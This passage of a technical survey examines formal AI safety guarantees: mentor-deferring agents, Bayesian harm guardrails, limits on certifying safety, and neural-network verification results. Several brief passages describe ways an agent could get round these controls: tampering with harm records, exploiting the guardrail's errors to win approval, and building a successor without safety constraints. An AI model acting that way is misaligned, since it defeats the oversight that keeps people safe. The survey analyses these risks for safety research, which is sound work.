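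Such a high β makes it harder for the agent to be useful. Cohen and Hutter expect an agent with β = 0.99 to outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their evidence makes 99% certain. The argument is much weaker for an agent that can rely only on patterns that are 99.999999% certain. The theorem covers beneficial events as well as harmful ones, so the agent would be as reluctant to cure a disease for the first time as to cause one. The theorem does not protect against an event that the mentor causes, or against later repetitions of that event.

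### Golden Handcuffs

A large enough possible penalty can make an agent similarly cautious, even if it doesn't optimise for the worst case. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, consider an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for rewards as low as −L. The agent maximises its average value over all world models, and hands control to a mentor whenever the best average it can achieve is −1 or lower. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it is cautious about anything new because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

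With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 for ever is enough to make the agent defer, even if the reward would otherwise always be 1. In the four-theory example, theory 4 has a probability of 2%, so it alone would make the agent defer to the mentor. An average includes every theory, but one with a small enough probability has too little effect to change the agent's decision.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy is never the first to cause E if

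L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one has no probability of failure and does not depend on the prior probability of the true environment. But each extra bit doubles the penalty. For an event that takes 100 bits to recognise, L has to exceed 10³⁰ even if C is zero.

A larger penalty also raises the limit on how often the agent may need help. The expected number of steps at which the safety rule calls a mentor is at most

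L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)),

where γ is the discount factor. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the true environment, this is about 7 million steps. With L = 10³⁰, the limit is too high to be of any practical use.

The agent also defers at random times, for stretches that slowly get longer, so that it can learn from several mentors. Deferring this way yields a rate of learning, which the 2020 result lacked, and the agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor at only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The rate is slow, since with γ = 0.99 the theorem's schedule leaves mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

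Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent might never exceed what its mentors can achieve if doing so would count as an unprecedented event. The mentors don't need to recognise every dangerous action, but they must act safely themselves, including in situations that another policy has created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop.

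### Choosing a theory that is both plausible and dangerous

The same reasoning can be used to check individual actions, whatever system proposes them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. One version chooses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction as the estimate. In the table this is theory 3, so the estimate is 0.60.

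The guarantee for this rule assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two theories are equivalent, and that the true theory has positive prior probability. Under these assumptions, with probability one, the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm after some finite number of observations. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. If the rule then picks a different theory, that theory has a lower posterior but at least as high a product of posterior and predicted harm, so its predicted harm must be higher.

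Nobody knows how large N is. If theory 4 is true in the example, the guarantee has not yet taken effect, and the estimate of 0.60 is too low because harm is certain. The estimate from the pessimistic rule with β = 0.95 is also too low. A guardrail with a cut-off of 0.10 would still reject this action, but it can approve other dangerous ones. Suppose another action has a harm probability of 0.03 under theories 1 to 3 and 1 under theory 4. The product is 0.021 for theory 1 and 0.020 for theory 4, so the rule uses theory 1's estimate of 0.03 and the guardrail approves the action. The pessimistic rule also gives 0.03, and the average is higher at 0.049 but still below the cut-off.

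An AI agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent draws from a fixed distribution. When they are not, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that also supports the precedent theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The simplest resulting bound is the highest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior. If δ is 0.1 and that prior is 0.02, the bound in the example is 0.048/0.002 = 24, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

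A better bound uses a set of theories. The method ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm predicted by any theory in the set. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set from the first observation onward, so the estimate is never too low.

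In the example, the fractions for the four theories are 1, 0.222, 0.082 and 0.020.

| α | Theories kept | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 3 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | All four | 1 |

The designer has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, so they don't know that theory's prior. A smaller α guards against less probable theories but rules out more actions.

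### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The agent had ten options and knew which of ten features each one had. It had to learn which features raised the reward, and at the start all 1,024 possible answers were equally likely. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most rewarding options were therefore also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

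For comparison, one guardrail used the true theory. It allowed almost no explosions with a strict cut-off, but explosions were common with a cut-off of 0.1. Repetition raises the risk, as with the fifty sites in the first section. If 25 actions each have a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The behaviour of the guardrail based on the set of theories depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over theories. The rule based on the highest product was about as conservative as a low α, although the assumptions behind its guarantee did not hold.

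Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 90% confidence requires α to be below about 0.0001. The guarantee therefore applies only near the low end of α's range, where the agent can do very little. At higher values of α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk more often than the theory guarantees. This count makes those values look safer than they were, because it comes mainly from the safer actions. For actions with a true explosion probability of one half, the estimates were usually too low.

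### Missing models, computation and false records

Except for the Golden Handcuffs safety bound, all these guarantees require the true model to have positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a coin, and the numbers here are ours. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, one giving heads a probability of 90% and the other 10%, but the coin is fair. When heads is three ahead, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the 90% theory, and when tails is three ahead, they are 729 to 1 against it. The lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. Pessimism doesn't solve the problem, since both theories are wrong.

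A designer can reduce this risk by including more models, but a larger class leaves less prior probability for each one. That pushes β closer to 1 and α closer to 0, and the larger class also requires more computation. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm considers every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards as far ahead as they matter, which is 459 steps with γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01. If each step has only eight possible outcomes, there are about 10⁴¹⁴ sequences.

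Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and to find theories that are both plausible and dangerous. The theorems do not cover these networks' errors, which an agent trained to get its actions approved might learn to exploit.

More data may not help if the records of harm are unreliable. A variable might show whether harm occurred, or whether somebody recorded harm. Both theories fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. If the agent then tampers with the records, the new data support the theory about recorded harm, which is the wrong one for safety. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail, so it could block the first act of tampering if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

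### A guardrail for a disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The paper calls it *disinterested* because its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the log-odds of a specified harmful event with and without the release, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set threshold or more.

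This guardrail uses the average over theories rather than the worst case. In the four-theory example, the average probability of harm is 0.085. If that probability were 0.01 without releasing the answer, the release would raise the log-odds of harm by about 2.2, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than an acceptable total, compared with withholding every answer. At every stage of training,

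probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody can calculate either number in practice, and the theorem assumes that C is finite.

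Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that can do severe harm only if the guardrail makes 100 errors for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. As with the AI system at 100 sites, though, a common cause could make that probability far higher. A predictor that failed to recognise one kind of psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors together. They acknowledge in the appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the training loss hardly penalises the relevant errors.

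The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than the true environment, so a predictor that leads to a hazard may not count as dangerous if the data give no hint of that hazard. Even with a perfect estimate of the posterior, the safety case has to assume that the total risk would be acceptable. If the increases added up, a hundred answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.1 would turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%.

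Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. As training brings the predictor closer to the posterior, the risk of deploying it approaches that of the ideal guardrail. This result does not cover predictors that are still some way from the posterior, and it relies on the same assumption about total risk. Both results also assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, so cases such as the poisoning emergency, where silence can do harm, would need a separate analysis.

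## Limits on certifying safety over unlimited inputs

Whether a safe policy exists, whether training will find it and whether anyone can verify that it is safe are separate questions. A chatbot that replies "Please call our office" to every message is easy to verify, because anyone can read its one line of code. A large language model might stay within a harm limit on every possible prompt even if nobody could prove it. Proving that a policy's safety cannot be verified would therefore not show that the policy is unsafe or that training cannot produce a safe one.

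### Checking 2ⁿ inputs

Suppose a system reads n switches, each on or off, and some combinations might make it do harm. Checking all 2ⁿ combinations at a billion per second would take about a second for 30 switches, 37 years for 60 and about 40 trillion years for 100.

We often don't need to check every input. If the code shows that the system does harm only when switches 1 and 2 are both on, we can ignore the other 98. But complexity theorists ask whether a single method is fast for every system, including the hardest ones. The question "Does this system have a harmful input?" is in the class *NP*, because a harmful input can be confirmed quickly once it is found. The opposite question, "Is this system safe on every input?", is in *coNP*. One harmful input proves that the system is not safe, but there may be no short proof that it is. A *coNP-complete* problem is at least as hard as every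 other problem in coNP, so no method solves all its cases quickly unless P = NP.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a violation in a network of rectified linear units is NP-complete. Such networks can encode logic puzzles. For example, if each variable is 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 for the one combination that breaks the condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" and 0 for the other seven. A network that adds up one such unit per condition outputs zero exactly when the input satisfies every condition. If an output of zero causes harm, verifying that the network is safe means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

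*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems of this kind with up to 100 variables and 500 conditions. The networks need at most 700 hidden units, which is tiny by modern standards. The organisers know in advance which problems have solutions, so they can catch verification programs that give wrong answers.

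Yao (2025) uses a similar construction in *The Alignment Trap* to prove that verifying safety is coNP-complete for policies that can compute any logical formula with m variables. The policy acts safely when the formula is true, so it is safe everywhere only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of variable values. The result also holds for any error tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ, because a single unsafe combination already gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ.

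Yao's proof implies that a tolerance of one in a billion falls outside this range for any sufficiently complex system, although Yao claims the opposite. With 30 variables, 2⁻³⁰ is already below one in a billion, and it halves with each further variable. At higher tolerances, a developer who accepts a small chance of a wrong verdict can use random tests, and the number needed does not depend on m.

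Yao also argues that no alignment technique can reliably remove a trigger hidden by cryptography. But in Yao's construction, about half of all inputs set off the catastrophe, so the chance that 20 random tests would all miss it is about one in a million. A rare trigger, like the factors of RSA-2048 in Christiano's example, would be a much more serious obstacle.

### Programs that may never stop

For general programs, verification can be impossible as well as slow. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on itself and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts.

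Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to other kinds of behaviour. Suppose a company had a checker that could tell whether any given program ever leaks the customer database. To find out whether some program M stops on input w, the company could write a wrapper that responds to every request by running M on w and then leaking the database. The wrapper leaks the database exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the general version of this argument, which works for every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

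The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. A checker can easily detect whether a program contains a command that reads the database. A program with no such command and no other route to the data cannot leak it. The checker will reject some harmless programs, such as one whose command never runs, but it will not approve a harmful one.

A limit on running time also makes the problem decidable if there are finitely many possible inputs, though solving it may still take far too long. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks only four units wide that repeatedly process their own output. As the time limit loosens, the difficulty of verification rises from NP to NEXP, where even confirming a proposed answer may take exponential time. With no time limit, the problem is undecidable.

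*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to transformers that can simulate any computer program. Deployed language models have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, so Agarwal accepts that only the NP-hardness result applies to them. An agent that can store unlimited data in external files is closer to a general program.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify safety properties in general across all possible finite hardware. The argument rests on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. However, Gumbau Mezquita also states that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, though sometimes very slowly. A developer normally needs to certify only the system it plans to release.

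### Systems that rewrite themselves

A developer might need a broader certificate if the system can change its own code. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

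The paper also claims that even when we know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. One of the paper's own examples contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and its successor keeps only the answer to input 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is correct. Whether an arbitrary program is safe in the first place is undecidable, but the claim assumes we already know the program is safe.

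Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. A possible counterexample is a delivery vehicle that can rewrite its route planner in any way, while a separate component that it cannot alter caps its speed at 30 kilometres per hour. Its routes could keep changing for ever without the vehicle exceeding that speed. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply when a designer restricts the permitted changes, but treats this as a loss of generality. How much the restriction limits the system's usefulness depends on what the system is for.

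The designer can also require the system to attach a proof of safety to each proposed change. A simple program can check a proof that it could never have found. This weakens another argument in the paper, that an adequate supervisor must be a general AI that needs another supervisor. However, the system has to give up safe changes that it cannot prove safe.

### What finitely many tests can show

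Yao and Gumbau Mezquita both prove that, for any finite list of tests, some program passes them all and does harm on an input outside the list. Passing tests therefore cannot by itself prove safety over an unlimited domain, but it can when combined with other knowledge. For example, if we know that harm is a linear function of one number, two exact measurements determine the harm for every input.

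Agarwal argues from the limits of testing that a fast verifier that never approves an unsafe system must reject some safe ones. In the main example, a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is safe and one with θ = 0.06 is unsafe, but they give the same outputs at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9.

A verifier that is given the safety threshold could distinguish the two systems by testing the input 0.05. In estimating how many safe systems the verifier must reject, Agarwal avoids this only by fixing the tests before choosing the threshold. A verifier that can read θ needs no tests. The proof assumes that two systems with the same test results must get the same verdict, which is true of testing from the outside but not of methods that analyse a network's parameters.

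### Whether the broader conclusions follow

Agarwal combines the results on computation and testing into a trilemma. No verifier can be *sound* (never certifying an unsafe system), *complete* (certifying every safe system) and *tractable* (running in polynomial time) at once. If P ≠ NP, the hardness results support the trilemma without the argument about tests.

An incomplete verifier fails to certify some safe systems, but it may still certify the one a developer wants to release, so incompleteness does not rule out a certificate of alignment. Such a certificate can also cover all inputs, though Agarwal's account of this option suggests it can cover only a limited region. For example, the cap on the delivery vehicle's speed holds for every possible input to its planner.

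*The Alignment Trap* reaches much stronger conclusions, including that no AI system can be suitable for safety-critical use. One of its theorems, which concerns finding safe policies rather than verifying them, states that safe networks have zero volume in the space of all parameter settings. This would mean that a random search almost never finds one. The proof slightly changes a safe network's parameters to reduce its safety margin, then asserts that the margin can always fall below the required level. This is false if the network's margin exceeds the requirement. If the requirement is 0.1 and the margin is 0.3, every sufficiently small change leaves the network safe, so the safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies (about 186) met the safety threshold.

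*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites both papers but concludes more narrowly that the hardness results limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment across open-ended conditions. This follows for exact guarantees about arbitrary systems, and Großmann accepts that restricted systems may be easy to verify. Großmann's broader claim that alignment is not solvable also relies on evidence that monitoring and training do not eliminate failures. This evidence counts against relying on current methods, but it does not show that every method must fail.

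Großmann also argues that a group of individually aligned systems can still cause harm. A certificate that one trading program is safe in an ordinary market does not cover a market where thousands of copies react to one another, unless the uncertainty set includes the other copies.

### Building systems that are easy to check

Developers can choose systems that they know how to verify. Suppose harm is max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x), where x is between 0 and 1, and the limit is 1.2. The true harm is always 1. A common method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates the range of each term separately. Each term is at most 1, so the method bounds the total at 2, which is too high to prove safety. If we split the range of x into five equal pieces, the bound is 1.2 in each piece. Five calculations therefore prove safety for infinitely many values of x. However, as with testing a grid of values, the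 number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

Agarwal used the method without splitting on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. It certified up to 49% of the square but failed at 64% and above. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but a simpler explanation is that the bounds were too crude or the network did not meet the requirement. The 32 units divide the square into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear in each, so checking the corners of every region would give an exact answer almost instantly.

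*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building systems only from components that have the required property, using operations that preserve it. For instance, if no layer of a network magnifies the difference between two inputs, a stack of 200 such layers doesn't either, so nobody has to check the whole stack. The main practical difficulty is defining which outputs are acceptable.

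Limiting how far ahead the guarantee extends can also make verification feasible. A robot with four possible moves has about a million sequences of ten moves, which a computer can check. A proof about a single step can sometimes cover an unlimited future. Suppose a vehicle's next speed is 0.9 times its current speed plus at most 2. If it is travelling at 20 or less, its next speed is at most 18 + 2 = 20, and the same calculation applies at every later step. Robust shielding similarly relies on a model restricted to finitely many states.

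A developer may also settle for a probabilistic guarantee, based on random tests or a prior over world models. Großmann objects that rare failures accumulate over millions of uses and can spread from one system to others. This is a good reason to demand a very low failure rate, but a probabilistic guarantee still has value, particularly where a single failure is recoverable.

Another proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann points out that its guarantees are only as good as the world model and the specification, a limitation that all robust constraints share.

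### What verifiers can prove now

The 2026 competition included 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network classifies images and has 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some problems on this network allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

Ladner and colleagues also report a larger experiment with α,β-CROWN, the program that won the competition. The experiment covered six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each. For each image, the program had 1,000 seconds to prove that the network would classify it correctly under every small change to its colour values, which run from 0 to 255. The developers had trained the networks to make such proofs easier.

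| Image set and largest change per colour value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved correct under every permitted change | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
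| TinyImageNet, 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 2 in either direction, each can take up to five values, and the image has up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ altered versions, too many to check individually. For 66% of the test images, the program proved that the standard network classifies every version correctly. It reached no answer in 5% of the 60,000 cases overall. The wide network was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, but the program timed out on it more than twice as often. The networks built to withstand changes of 8 were much less accurate.

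These proofs cover only small changes to particular images. Another set of problems requires proofs over an entire bounded region of states. Its nine control tasks have states described by two to six numbers and use networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier has to prove that a set of states is safe and that the system never leaves it, as in the example of the vehicle's speed. The proof also depends on an accurate model of the system's dynamics.

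The networks in the competition are far smaller than a modern language model. One set of problems uses image transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another concerns sentences, but the network to verify has only about 4,000 parameters and receives 30 numbers that a language model has computed from the text. The proof covers a box around the numbers for known rewordings of a sentence, but not the language model or a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

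Verification programs can also make mistakes. Many assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network's behaviour very close to a limit may depend on the software that runs it. The competition's organisers subtract 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. Verification programs have become much easier to write, though. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely the work of AI. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

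For now, a developer of a large language model could verify a small filter that screens the model's inputs. The certificate would cover the filter's decisions within the verified region, but not what the model does with the messages the filter lets through.
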